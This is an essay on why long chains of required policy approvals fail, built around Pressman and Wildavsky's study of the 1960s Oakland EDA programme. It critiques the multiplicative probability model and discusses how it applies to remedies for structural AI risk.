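# Why long chains of policy action fail, and how chains of action against structural AI risk can be shortened or run in parallel

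## The Oakland case and what a clearance is

Policy implementation is the work of turning a law or a budget line into a service, a building or a change in how people behave, through contracts, permits, hiring and inspections. Political scientists began studying it as a subject in its own right in the early 1970s, when they were trying to explain why the American social programmes of the 1960s had so often disappointed. In the best-known answer, *Implementation* (1973, third edition 1984), Pressman and Wildavsky, two political scientists at Berkeley, argued that a policy which needs many separate agreements can fail even when nobody opposes it, because it can stall at each one.

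The argument matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because many remedies for its dangers would need legislatures, regulators, companies and foreign governments to act one after another. If such long sequences rarely work, these remedies are weaker than they look. But there is less evidence for the argument than the book's fame suggests. *The thesis of incongruent implementation* (Hupe, 2011) restates it as the thesis that the more links there are between intention and result, the smaller the chance that the two will match. The paper adds that hardly anyone had investigated this since a critique by Elinor Bowen in 1982. The argument began with one city and is best treated as a hypothesis.

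### Twenty-three million dollars for Oakland

In 1965 Congress set up the Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, to bring work to places with persistently high unemployment. That August people rioted in the Watts district of Los Angeles, and officials feared that Oakland, California, would be next. Wicker (1973), a resident of twenty years, recalled in a review titled *Implementation* that Oakland had a highly competent city manager, capable department heads and a port commission known worldwide for container shipping, and that they had already given EDA detailed plans for public works. Many of Oakland's young unemployed, however, had left school without the most basic skills, and the economist William Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, called the city a very difficult target with a low probability of success.

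In April 1966, within months of starting, EDA announced about $23 million in grants and loans for public works and a smaller sum for loans to local businesses. Nearly all the public works money was for two projects of the Port of Oakland, the public body that ran the harbour and the airport: a marine terminal, and an aircraft hangar for the charter airline World Airways. A press photograph of 29 April 1966, held by the Oakland Museum of California, shows the architect's drawing of the hangar, and its caption gives the price as $10.6 million. According to the notes on the back, the hangar would be large enough for the Lockheed C-5A, the biggest jet then under construction, and the airline meant to bring together its maintenance, flight operations and head office there.

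EDA wanted the buildings as a way to create jobs. The employers who would use the new facilities had to commit to hiring unemployed people from Oakland, especially members of minority groups.

Quite a few organisations were involved. EDA's leadership and operating departments in Washington took part, as did its regional office in Seattle and a special task force for Oakland. The Department of Labor and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare joined because the unemployed would need training. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had questions about the hangar, and the Navy had an interest in the waterfront. The local participants were the Port, the mayor and city government, World Airways and the leaders of Oakland's black community. Hardly any of these participants disliked the programme. The Port would get modern facilities, the airline a headquarters,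 the city some jobs and perhaps a summer with less unrest, and EDA a chance to prove itself in a large city. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), an essay looking back on the book, describes the same starting position, in which Congress had appropriated the money, local actors seemed well disposed and there was little visible conflict.

*Implementation* concludes that four and a half years later the construction was only partly complete, the business loans had petered out, and few of the minority jobs existed. O'Toole's stronger claim that "almost nothing had happened on the ground" goes too far, because a good deal was eventually built, though late and over budget. Miernyk reports agency figures showing that EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in Oakland by the end of 1972. *Implementation* itself exempts one small venture, the West Oakland Health Center, from its judgement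 of failure. World Airways also got a hangar in the end. A National Academies Press study of airport property includes a picture of a building at Oakland airport whose first occupant was the airline, and this is probably the hangar that EDA helped to pay for.

### Seventy clearances

Wicker, who knew the people, read the book as a story of disagreements over detail and "petty jealousies" between agencies. But in the book's own account, in a phrase that O'Toole quotes, the causes of failure "were of a prosaic and everyday character". People had to reach agreements and then keep them, and a long list of participants had to approve one thing after another. The book calls this the "complexity of joint action".

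The core of Pressman and Wildavsky's book is its seven reasons why a participant may want a project and still hold it up. The project may compete with one of the participant's existing commitments. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare found this when EDA's training proposal threatened to draw on the same scarce funds as a training centre it already supported. A participant may also prefer other work, as did many EDA staff, who thought the agency belonged in small towns and the countryside. It may be busy, like the Port's engineers, who had other facilities to design. It may depend on people who feel no urgency. It may disagree about who should lead, or about which legal procedure applies. Or it may fully support the project but have no power to help. A count of supporters and opponents in 1966 would have missed all these causes of delay, because none of them amounts to opposition.

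Miernyk's summary supports the point about urgency. EDA set up its task force, mostly of young staff members, to speed up the Oakland projects. The permanent staff in Washington did not share its urgency, and Miernyk found no evidence that the task force had made anything go faster.

To show how much agreement the programme needed, Pressman and Wildavsky went through its history and marked every occasion on which somebody had to decide something before work could continue. For each, they counted the separate participants who had to consent. They found about 30 of these occasions, which they called decision points, and about 70 consents, which they called clearances. Both terms are still used in the literature.

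A *clearance* is one agreement, approval or action by one actor that the policy needs in order to go on. A *decision point* is an occasion when the policy needs one or more clearances. For example, settling the airline's plan for hiring the unemployed was one decision point, but it took several clearances because the airline had to commit itself, a local review board had to look at the plan, and EDA had to accept it. By the book's figures, the average decision point in Oakland needed between two and three clearances.

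A *chain* is the ordered set of steps by which an initial decision or finding should produce an outcome, and a *link* is one step of it together with the actor who must take it. Reduced to its bones, the hangar chain ran like this:

1. EDA grants and lends the money.
2. The Port designs the hangar and has it built.
3. World Airways leases it and expands its business.
4. World Airways hires more people.
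5. The people it hires are Oakland residents who had been out of work.

Each of these links contained many hidden clearances. The *implementation gap* is the difference between what policymakers decided and what people then did. In late 1970 it consisted of unfinished buildings, lapsed loans and missing jobs.

The figure of 70 deserves some caution because it depends on how finely the actors are divided. Counting EDA's Washington and Seattle offices as a single actor would lower it, and counting the Port's board and engineers separately would raise it. *Implementation* multiplies probabilities along the list to show that good odds at every clearance can still leave poor odds for the whole, so the result of that calculation also depends on how the actors are divided.

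O'Toole's broader reservation is that the book told a gripping story and then fitted a theory to it. The case is solid as a record of events. Wicker mentions hundreds of interviews over four years, and the book belonged to a series of at least six volumes from a research partnership between Berkeley and the city. *The Oakland Project and Its Legacy*, an essay by jaeyk, recounts the partnership's history. The weakness is in the step from that record to the general claim. The book examined a programme that had disappointed, found many clearances in it, and concluded that the clearances were to blame. It did not compare this programme with a successful one that also had 70 clearances, so it is hard to know whether a long list of approvals distinguishes failures or is typical of any large public works programme when studied closely.

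O'Toole also calls the book's claim of near-complete originality "dubious", because it ignored almost the whole field of public administration. Van Meter and Van Horn made the same complaint soon after the book appeared. In *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), they called its dismissal of earlier work "unnecessarily harsh and short-sighted" and pointed to decades of research on how organisations change, how superiors get subordinates to comply, and what happens to court rulings after judges issue them. They also named direct predecessors, including Herbert Kaufman's 1960 study of the US Forest Service and Martha Derthick's 1972 account of a failed federal plan to build new communities on government land. The criticism about originality matters less today than the one about method, but the two are connected because wider reading would have supplied cases to compare.

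### Not carried out, or carried out and no use

Van Meter and Van Horn distinguish three things that people tend to conflate when they say a disappointing programme "failed": the policy, meaning what officials decided; its performance, meaning how far the promised services reached people; and its impact on the original problem. Good performance is necessary for success but not sufficient, because a policy can perform well and still have no impact if its designers misunderstood the problem.

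Implementation failure is a gap between policy and performance. *Design failure* occurs when people carry out the policy but it does not have the effect its designers expected. The two need different remedies, since reducing the number of clearances will not fix a plan that would not have worked anyway. Van Meter and Van Horn worried that observers too readily blame the plan when the fault lies in delivery. With Oakland, the risk is blaming delivery when the plan was also at fault. The case is famous for its clearances, so it is easy to overlook the book's chapter on the economic theory behind the programme, which concludes that the theory was wrong.

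On this view, the mistake was to subsidise capital in the hope of creating jobs. According to a passage that Miernyk quotes, EDA could have paid a wage subsidy once a company had taken on minority workers. Instead, it helped companies build, and "expanded their capital on the promise that they would later hire the right people". A company with a new hangar has already received its benefit. It may then need fewer new workers than it forecast, or it may hire experienced mechanics from elsewhere.

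Some evidence from outside Oakland supports this. Miernyk describes a consultants' study of forty firms that had each received more than $100,000 in federal development loans. The loans totalled some $23 million, about the size of the Oakland package, and the firms created an estimated 1,800 jobs. Only 11 percent of the jobs went to people who had been unemployed, and another 12 percent to newcomers to the labour force. The consultants still judged that the benefits far exceeded the costs. They may have been right, but most of the benefit went to workers above the poverty line. The comparison is loose because these were loans to firms, not public works, but it suggests that the last link of the Oakland chain, from a new job to an unemployed person in that job, would have been weak even if the earlier ones had gone smoothly.

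Miernyk was not persuaded that capital subsidies are hopeless. He thought the American ones had been too small to interest large corporations. He also noted that Britain had tried a general wage subsidy, at roughly 7 percent of the wage bill, and found it costly and unselective. He preferred a combination of capital and wage subsidies.

The mayor of Oakland, John Reading, disputed that the jobs had failed to appear. In an indignant letter of December 1973, written after the *New York Times* had reviewed the book favourably, he said the Port had told him that the marine terminal and the industrial park had produced more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them, or some 2,000, for minority workers. Miernyk, who had a copy of the letter, found the claim difficult to judge. The official labour figures covered five counties together and could not isolate one port, though they showed unemployment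 in the whole area rising from 5.0 to 5.7 percent between 1965 and 1972. The figure of 5,000 is probably generous, because the Port was reporting on its own projects and some of the jobs at a new terminal would have existed anyway. But if even half of it was right, much of the apparent failure in Oakland was delay, and the book's account ended too early.

The usual reading is that Oakland suffered from both kinds of failure, and the evidence on balance favours it. The clearances explain why the buildings came late and cost too much, but not fully why so few of the unemployed found work. The two problems also made each other worse. Because EDA paid first and relied on promises about hiring, it needed plans, reviews and approvals to hold employers to their word, and each of these added clearances that it might have avoided by paying after employers had hired.

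### Risks that lie in the structure

*Structural AI risk* is the risk of harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe set out the idea in a 2019 essay, *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Most discussion at the time divided the dangers into accidents, where a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses a working system to do harm. In both cases, people look for the event just before the harm and for somebody who could have acted differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted people to also ask how the technology changes the situation everyone is acting in. One of their examples is nuclear deterrence. If AI makes it easier to locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, each side becomes less sure that its weapons would survive a first strike, and so has more reason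 to fire early in a crisis. This may happen even when every system works as intended and everyone involved is trying to avoid a war.

The fullest diagnosis of such a risk so far is *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published in January 2025. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and ideas spread only if people care to repeat them. Votes and consumer choices matter too, but they get much of their force from this dependence. If AI systems become cheaper and better substitutes for people in one role after another, institutions will depend on people less and be under less pressure to look after their interests. This could happen without a sudden seizure of power or a conspiracy among machines, since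 each replacement can be a sensible decision for whoever makes it. Changes in one sphere also affect the others. For example, wealth that no longer flows through human labour can buy political influence, and politics in turn sets the rules of the economy. In the extreme case the paper describes, people lose their influence and can no longer regain it. The argument is based on incentives rather than measurements, and it assumes that AI will come to replace people across most of what they now do.

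Remedies for this kind of risk tend to involve many actors, because the incentive at fault affects all of them. The maker of a defective product can recall it, but if companies are handing decisions to AI because their rivals do, one company that holds back takes on higher costs and loses business, and the overall trend barely changes. A remedy has to reach most of the competitors, which usually means legislation, and may require several governments to act if the competitors operate from different countries. Enforcing a rule also takes standards bodies and auditors to establish who is complying, a regulator with staff and a budget, and eventually the courts. The remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose, from measuring human influence to protecting it, nearly all depend on such institutions. According to their diagnosis, these institutions may be losing their reasons to act on people's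 behalf while the remedies are still under discussion.

This is only a tendency. Where an incentive runs through a single supplier or procurement rule, one actor may be able to change it. Oakland is also not a close match. It had one agency with the money in hand and participants who wanted the result, whereas a rule that slows the replacement of people by AI would cost some powerful firms a great deal, and they would probably resist it. The distinction between the two kinds of failure applies more directly. A law might require a human to approve every important decision that an AI system proposes, and every company might comply by having an employee approve several hundred an hour without reading them. Every clearance would then be in place, but the people affected would have no more say than before.

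## How the chance of success falls as required steps multiply

Pressman and Wildavsky used their list of the clearances needed in Oakland to calculate a programme's chance of success. If each clearance has a 90 percent chance of coming through and a single refusal ends the programme, then out of a thousand programmes, about 900 get past the first clearance, 810 past the second and 729 past the third. Only about 349 get past the tenth.

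If each of *n* clearances has the same chance *p*, and the answer to one has no bearing on the others, the chance *P* of obtaining them all is

P = pⁿ

When the chances differ, the formula becomes the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Either version is a *multiplicative model*, a calculation that multiplies the probabilities of all the links a policy needs to get the probability of the whole. For Oakland's 70 clearances it gives these results:

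| Chance at each clearance | Chance of obtaining all 70 | Clearances needed to push the whole below even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 14 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 69 |

The middle column uses figures that Elinor Bowen recalculated in the *Journal of Public Policy* in 1982. She noted that the book's figures differ slightly, and repeating the multiplication confirms hers. At 80 percent per clearance, which most officials would call strong support, the programme has about one chance in six million of succeeding. At 99 percent, it has about one chance in two.

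The last column comes from solving pⁿ = 0.5 for the number of steps, which gives n = ln 0.5 / ln p. For p = 0.90, n is 0.693 / 0.105, or 6.6, so the seventh clearance takes the chain below even odds. Solving for p instead gives p = 0.5^(1/n), the chance of success each step needs for the whole chain to have even odds. This is 0.933 for 10 steps, 0.966 for 20, and 0.990 for Oakland's 70. To keep even odds, the risk of refusal at each step can be at most about 0.69 / n, so doubling the length of a chain means roughly halving the risk at each step.

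If each of 70 clearances had a 95 percent chance of agreement, fewer than three programmes in a hundred would ever be completed, yet the federal government has built many dams, roads and airports. O'Toole writes that the book's readers learn to expect frequent problems and perhaps the occasional success. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, calls this mismatch a paradox, because under the model's arithmetic any federal programme's success needs explaining. Either clearances come through far more reliably than 95 percent of the time, or they do not combine as the formula assumes.

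### Five assumptions, tried on Oakland

The formula is exact only under five conditions, and Oakland met none of them fully.

First, every clearance must be necessary to the same outcome. The Oakland programme was a bundle of projects, and the Port went on building its terminal when the business loans gradually stopped. Losing one project reduces the total but doesn't bring it to zero. To the extent that the list of 70 clearances covers more than one project, it also overstates how many any single building needed.

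The calculation also assumes that every clearance has the same chance of success. This was untrue of a programme in which the Port stood to gain modern facilities, while the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare stood to lose training money that it had already committed elsewhere. Correcting the assumption lowers the estimate, because unequal chances have a lower product than equal ones with the same average. Ten steps at 0.90 each give 0.35, while nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.45 give only 0.28. Even if the nine were certain to succeed, the chance of completing all ten would be only 0.45.

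The third condition is independence, meaning that knowing one answer does not help predict the next. One reason to doubt this is that only about 20 actors gave the 70 clearances, so the average actor had to agree three or four times. An agency's first two approvals of a project are good evidence about its third. In the extreme case, each actor decides once and sticks to it, which leaves 20 separate decisions. At 95 percent each, the chance that all 20 actors approve is 0.36, about thirteen times the 0.028 in the table. The chance for Oakland probably lies between these two figures, because the same actor can approve one thing and balk at another, as the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare did with training schemes.

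The chance of passing every clearance depends heavily on whether the clearances are independent. Suppose a hundred programmes face the same 70 clearances, each of which would stop five of the hundred. If all 70 would stop the same five, the other 95 survive. If the first 20 each stop a different five, none survive. A 95 percent rate of agreement at each clearance is therefore compatible with any overall success rate from zero to 95 percent, depending on how far the clearances stop the same programmes.

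A fourth condition is that each actor gives one final answer. Much of what the book records in Oakland was delay rather than refusal, because engineers had other facilities to design and officials disagreed about procedure. World Airways eventually got its hangar. A model that allows only "yes" or "no" misclassifies each of these delays.

Finally, the formula requires the outcome to be all or nothing, so it can't represent a partial result like Oakland's. By the end of 1972, the city had more than $26 million worth of projects and an unknown but probably substantial number of jobs.

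Bowen's paper relaxed several of these conditions by considering implementers who try again after a refusal, settle several clearances in one negotiation, use each agreement to win the next, or cut the policy down to something easier to approve. It used the same branch of mathematics but reached a much more hopeful estimate. This seriously weakens the table as evidence, because the same 70 clearances lead to the opposite conclusion when implementers behave as they usually do.

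### Alexander's objections

Hupe observes that work on the thesis nearly stopped after Bowen. Alexander, an urban planning scholar at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, is one of the few who continued it. He tested how sensitive the model is to its inputs, looked for evidence behind its probabilities, and compared it with how implementation usually proceeds. He concluded that the model's "proof" depends on its assumptions and computations, that its probability estimates have no empirical basis, and that it fits only one special case.

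Small changes in the chance of success at each step greatly change the chance that the whole chain succeeds. With 70 clearances, raising the chance at each from 0.95 to 0.96 doubles the overall chance, from 0.028 to 0.057. At 0.98 it is 0.24, and at 0.99 it is 0.495. Nobody can tell from interviews whether a port commission is 96 or 98 percent likely to accept a revised drawing, but across 70 clearances that difference changes the result fourfold. Because long chains magnify small errors in the estimates, the model is least reliable for the many-step programmes it was supposed to explain.

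The objection about evidence is the most damaging of the three. The values 80, 90, 95 and 99 percent are round numbers that cover the range from hopeless to fair, and are not based on how often agencies grant the consents that programmes request. A researcher could in principle measure this for one kind of clearance, such as environmental permits for harbour works, by recording how many applicants asked, how many got an answer and how many got the answer they wanted. Without such figures, the table shows what would follow if agencies agreed at a given rate, but not whether they do agree at that rate.

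The formula describes the special case of a programme that needs a fixed list of separate approvals, each from a body with no stake in what the others do. A treaty that a set number of parliaments must ratify comes close, at least on paper. But in most programmes, participants bargain, go back to earlier questions, and drop requirements that prove too troublesome.

Alexander also suggests that successful implementation may need organisations to depend on one another. This nearly reverses the usual reading of Oakland, which follows Pressman and Wildavsky in treating each additional participant as one more place where a project can get stuck. Organisations that need something from each other have a reason to keep agreeing. The Port wanted EDA's money and EDA wanted buildings to show Congress, which probably helps to explain why the construction went ahead. There was no such incentive to keep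 the promise to hire the unemployed, because EDA had paid in advance.

Despite these objections, the model still shows that adding a step that might fail, while changing nothing else, can never raise the chance that the whole chain succeeds. But a new step can also change the odds of later ones. A review board that looks at an airline's hiring plan is one more body to satisfy, but its approval may also reassure community leaders whose opposition would have stopped the project later. In that case, the longer chain is more likely to succeed. The number of steps alone therefore doesn't show whether an added step helps or hurts.

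### How finely to divide

The calculated chance of success also depends on what counts as one step, which has to be decided before any probability is assigned. The Oakland list can be counted in at least three ways, as about 20 actors, 30 decision points or 70 clearances. With 95 percent agreement at each step, the chance of success for the same programme is 36 percent counting by actors, 21 percent by decision points and 3 percent by clearances.

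The probability assigned to each step should depend on how finely the process is divided. Suppose a decision point has a 90 percent chance of success, and closer study shows that it involves three consents. The decision point is no riskier than before, because it always required all three. If the consents are equally risky and independent, each has a chance of 0.90^(1/3), or about 0.965, and multiplying them gives the original 90 percent. Assigning each consent a 90 percent chance would wrongly lower the estimate to 73 percent, a 17-point drop caused only by describing the same decision in more detail.

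Any plan looks hopeless if it is divided into enough steps and each step is given a modest chance of failure. Posting a letter involves finding an envelope, writing the address, buying a stamp, walking to the box and a dozen further steps by the postal service. If each of those 16 steps had a 90 percent chance of success, fewer than one letter in five would arrive. People know from experience that this estimate is wrong. They have no such experience with an unfamiliar policy, so they can mistake a long, detailed list of obstacles for evidence that it will fail.

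The number of links in a chain depends on how an analyst divides it, unlike the number of actors with a veto. Two analysts can study the same treaty and count 8 links or 40. The claim that chains of 40 links rarely succeed is therefore meaningful only with a rule for what counts as a link.

### The multiple stage fallacy

There is a standard way to multiply without assuming independence. For three steps A, B and C,

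P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Each factor after the first is a *conditional probability*, the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps have. The equation therefore holds however strongly the steps influence each other, and pⁿ is exact if *p* is the conditional chance at every step. But 95 percent is then a much bolder claim, because it would mean that whoever had to give Oakland's seventieth clearance, with 69 agreements signed and a hangar half built, would still refuse one time in twenty.

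Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning, has argued that people who estimate a probability by multiplying the chances of each stage nearly always get it wrong. The entry *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates his argument with a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the six. Prediction markets, where people bet on events, then put his chance of nomination at 75 percent, while Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25 percent at most.

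The entry describes three errors. The first is to use each stage's chance of success as it looked at the outset, instead of its chance given that every earlier stage succeeded. A candidate who has won four contests against expectation is probably stronger than he first appeared, and forecasters find it hard to revise their view far enough when they only imagine the victories. The second is to treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to make the sixth, a fight at the party convention, unnecessary. The third is to choose moderate probabilities out of habit. Few people like to write 99 percent, so each additional stage lowers the overall probability, and a sceptic who wants a low figure will be tempted to list more stages.

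The entry concedes that Silver may have been right to give a low figure in advance, since the nomination surprised many people. Correcting his first error roughly triples his estimate but still leaves it low. If his four early stages stay at 50 percent each, the chance of reaching late March is about 6 percent. Multiplying that by the market's 75 percent instead of his 25 percent gives a little under 5 percent for the nomination, compared with his 2. This is a single case, and Yudkowsky picked it after the result had embarrassed Silver, so it cannot show how often staged estimates come out too low.

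Yudkowsky nevertheless calls the approach "a doomed methodology" and advises against using it at all. Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), after Yudkowsky had singled out one of his estimates as an egregious example. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies after death in the hope of later revival, would succeed for him. He replied that his probabilities had been conditional from the start, as a footnote said. He had left out alternative routes because he put the only serious candidate, physical revival without first scanning the brain, below 0.1 percent. He also said he had fixed in advance the probability at which he would sign up and had wanted his estimate to exceed it, so he was not looking for a reason to say no.

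Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen A, B and C happen and to judge D as if one had really seen them, and he counted this as a reason to take staged predictions less seriously. He still thought the method was better than guessing the overall probability directly. His main evidence was the conversion funnel, which online businesses use to predict sales. They estimate what share of people will get through each step on the way to a purchase, then multiply the shares. In Kaufman's experience, this works far better than a single guess at the final result.

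The funnel is a good example, but it supports a narrower claim than he makes. A business with many visitors can measure what share of those who reached the payment page went on to pay. That share is a conditional probability because it counts only people who completed the earlier steps. Policy chains rarely provide such data, since few governments have attempted the same sequence of approvals often enough to measure it. Staged estimates work when somebody has measured the stages, and nobody had done so in Oakland, which is another way of arriving at Alexander's objection.

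However, Yudkowsky's advice to drop the method goes too far. Someone who doesn't break a chain into stages still has to estimate the whole chain's chance of success, and that estimate can also be wrong.

### Errors in both directions

Psychologists have found that people tend to be too optimistic when they judge a chain of steps by intuition. A 1974 passage by Daniel Kahneman, reproduced on the website Farnam Street, reports that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. He attributes this to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single step, say 90 percent, and adjust too little for the number of steps.

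The same page seems to illustrate Kahneman's account by accident. It describes an aeroplane with 2,000 independent parts, each of which works 99 percent of the time, and gives the chance that at least one part fails as 86 percent. That figure is correct for parts that work 99.9 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the chance that all 2,000 work is about two in a billion. The mistake makes the chain look far safer than it is, which is the direction his account would predict.

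Unpacking an event into its parts can push an estimate the other way. Kaufman admits that the first version of his cryonics estimate contained so many categories of "other" failure that together they gave a 75 percent chance of failing for reasons he had not specified. That total came from adding up a modest number for each category, not from discovering a large unknown danger. One person's spreadsheet is thin evidence, but it illustrates the mechanism in Yudkowsky's third error, in which small errors at each step produce a large error overall. If 20 steps each have a true chance of success of 0.98, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.67. An estimator who puts each step at 0.95, three points too low, gets 0.36.

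A minister who considers a plan as a whole will probably overestimate its chance of success, and an analyst who lists its 40 obstacles will probably underestimate it. When both have judged the same plan, the true chance may well lie between their estimates, and the size of the gap gives some idea of how uncertain both estimates are.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone can make a plan look too promising by listing many routes to success, just as a sceptic can make it look too unlikely by listing many stages. If ten independent routes each have a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. If the true figure for each is 5 percent, that chance is only 40 percent.

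### Rules for counting links

The objections suggest a procedure for estimating the chance of success. It keeps the number of steps listed from determining the estimate, though it cannot make up for missing data.

1. State the outcome and the date before counting anything. "A hangar by 1970", "a hangar at some point" and "jobs for unemployed people from Oakland" have different chains and different chances, and much of the argument about whether Oakland failed is really about which of them to use.

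2. Count a step only if the plan stops without it. A useful test is whether any similar plan has gone ahead after a refusal at that point. If some have, the step is an obstacle and not a clearance, and the way round it belongs in the calculation.

3. Begin a new link only where a different actor decides, or where the same actor decides on the basis of something it did not know before. Three signatures from one office on one afternoon make one link. Two approvals from the same office, with an election or a doubled budget between them, make two.

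4. When dividing a link, divide its risk as well. The product of the parts has to equal the earlier estimate for the whole. If it comes out lower, the analyst should be able to name the new danger that the closer look revealed, and otherwise should raise the figures for the parts.

5. Make each probability conditional, and write down what the earlier successes would show. By the time a national regulator drafts the rules under a new law, a majority has voted for that law and its opponents have lost at least once. An estimate for the drafting stage should take this as given.

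6. Use measured rates where they exist, and allow very high figures for routine consents. If an office approves 995 of every 1,000 applications of a certain kind, then 0.995 is the right number for an ordinary application, however overconfident it looks. An analyst who will not go above 0.90 turns twenty such formalities, with a true combined chance of about 0.90, into a chance of 0.12.

7. Include the links that nobody approves. The last link of the hangar chain was that the airline's new employees would be people who had been out of work, and no permit could bring that about. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that once the money was available the Port had a 95 percent chance of building the hangar, the airline then had a 90 percent chance of expanding into it and an 80 percent chance of hiring, and there was a 30 percent chance that enough of the jobs would go to the unemployed.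 The chain as a whole has a chance of about 21 percent. Making the first three links certain raises this only to 30 percent, so an analyst who counted nothing but clearances would have spent all the effort in the wrong place.

8. Calculate the result at least twice, with a coarse division and a fine one, and with a low and a high figure for the doubtful links. Then compare it with the share of similar programmes that reached the same outcome, if anyone has counted them. When a plan has a 40 percent chance with 8 links and 2 percent with 35, the difference comes from the method of division, and the analyst has not yet learned anything about the plan.

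## Repeated attempts, momentum and shared causes of failure

In the multiplicative model, one refusal ends the programme. In practice, implementers usually ask again later, try someone else in the same office, or return with a letter from an actor who has already agreed. When Elinor Bowen included this behaviour in the calculation, Oakland's 70 clearances looked quite manageable. How far her optimism is justified depends on why people refuse and whether several refusals have the same cause.

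### Asking again

*Persistence* means making more than one attempt at a clearance. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and earlier answers have no bearing on later ones, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of getting the clearance is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Raising this to the 70th power gives the chance of obtaining Oakland's whole list:

| Chance at each try | One try | Two tries | Three tries | Ten tries |
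|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.00009 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.00000016 | 0.057 | 0.57 | over 0.999 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.495 | 0.932 | over 0.999 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 0.84 | 0.99 | over 0.999 |

If each try has an even chance of success, ten tries raise the probability of passing a single clearance to 0.999 and of passing all 70 to 0.93. But at two weeks a try, the worst case, in which a programme uses all ten tries at every clearance, one after another, would take 1,400 weeks, or more than 26 years. An implementer who stops at the first "yes" needs only about two tries per clearance on average. The average programme would then take a little over five years, which is still longer than Pressman and Wildavsky waited before judging the Oakland programme.

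Bowen's table of results seems to contain an error. It appears to give 0.932 for two tries at 0.90, but two tries raise the chance of each clearance to 0.99, and 0.99⁷⁰ is 0.495. The figure of 0.932 is correct for three tries. She may have meant two further tries after a first refusal, or the number may be in the wrong column. Her general point holds either way, since even 0.495 is about 800 times the chance with a single try at each clearance.

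More seriously, the formula assumes that every refusal is due to chance. Suppose half the gatekeepers are well disposed and agree with probability 0.9 at each try, while the other half are reluctant and agree with probability 0.1. The average chance at a first try is 0.5, as in the top row of the table. After ten tries, almost all the well-disposed gatekeepers have agreed, but each reluctant one has only a 0.65 probability of having done so. The average link therefore succeeds with probability 0.83 instead of 0.999. If 35 of the 70 gatekeepers are reluctant, the chance that all of them agree within ten tries is 0.65³⁵, about three in ten million. For the whole chain to have an even chance of success, the implementer would have to be ready to try each reluctant gatekeeper 38 times.

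A refusal is also evidence about what kind of gatekeeper the implementer faces. In this example, the implementer doesn't know the kind before the first try and has an even chance of success. After one refusal, the gatekeeper is reluctant with probability 0.9, so the chance of success drops to 0.18, and then to 0.11 after two. A second identical request may be worth making because it takes little effort, but by the third the implementer would probably do better to change the request or find out what the objection is.

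Gatekeepers can change their minds, of course, though perhaps not within a fortnight. Reliability engineers have a formula that fits this case. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a paper from Boeing's research laboratories, consider a machine that breaks down at an average rate λ and returns to service at an average rate μ. If the machine is out of order now, the chance that it will be working after a time *t* is

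μ / (λ + μ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t))

An office that alternates between willing and unwilling spells, each lasting a year on average, would follow the same formula with λ and μ both equal to one per year. The chance of finding it willing is about 4 percent two weeks after a refusal, 32 percent after six months and 43 percent after a year. Ten requests in twenty weeks are therefore worth far less than ten independent tries, because most of them fall within the same spell. Spacing them out restores much of the independence that the persistence formula assumes, but it makes the programme even slower.

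Asking again would have resolved some of the Oakland delays but not others. It made sense to ask the Port's busy engineers again a few months later, but a tenth request for the training money that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare was protecting would have met the same objection as the first. Bowen's table is therefore a fair guide to clearances that are delayed because the gatekeeper is busy, but a poor guide to those that conflict with what the gatekeeper wants.

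### When one agreement brings the next

In a *bandwagon*, each clearance obtained makes the next more likely. A mayor who hesitates to back a project alone may find it easier once a federal agency has paid for the drawings, and a second bank usually considers who lent first. Under Bowen's assumptions about how fast the odds rise, a programme that starts with a 0.80 chance at the first clearance has a 0.136 chance of obtaining all 70, and one that starts at 0.90 has a 0.634 chance. With constant odds, those chances would be about one in six million and one in 1,600.

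A simpler rule gives similar results and shows more clearly where the improvement comes from. If each agreement adds one percentage point to the chance of the next, until agreement is certain, a programme that starts at 0.80 reaches certainty after 20 clearances, and the remaining 50 add no risk. Its overall chance of success is 0.80 × 0.81 × 0.82 × … × 0.99 = 0.10. A programme that starts at 0.90 has only ten risky clearances, and its overall chance is 0.57. The length of the list hardly matters under this rule, because a programme with 700 clearances would have the same chance as one with 70.

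About nine in ten of the programmes that start at 0.80 and fail do so within the first ten steps.

Nobody measured how fast the probability of agreement rises, so Alexander's objection to the original model's probabilities applies here too. If each agreement added only a tenth of a percentage point, the probability would still be only 0.87 at the last clearance, and the chain would almost certainly fail. The model is useful for comparing tactics, but it can't show that a given programme will succeed.

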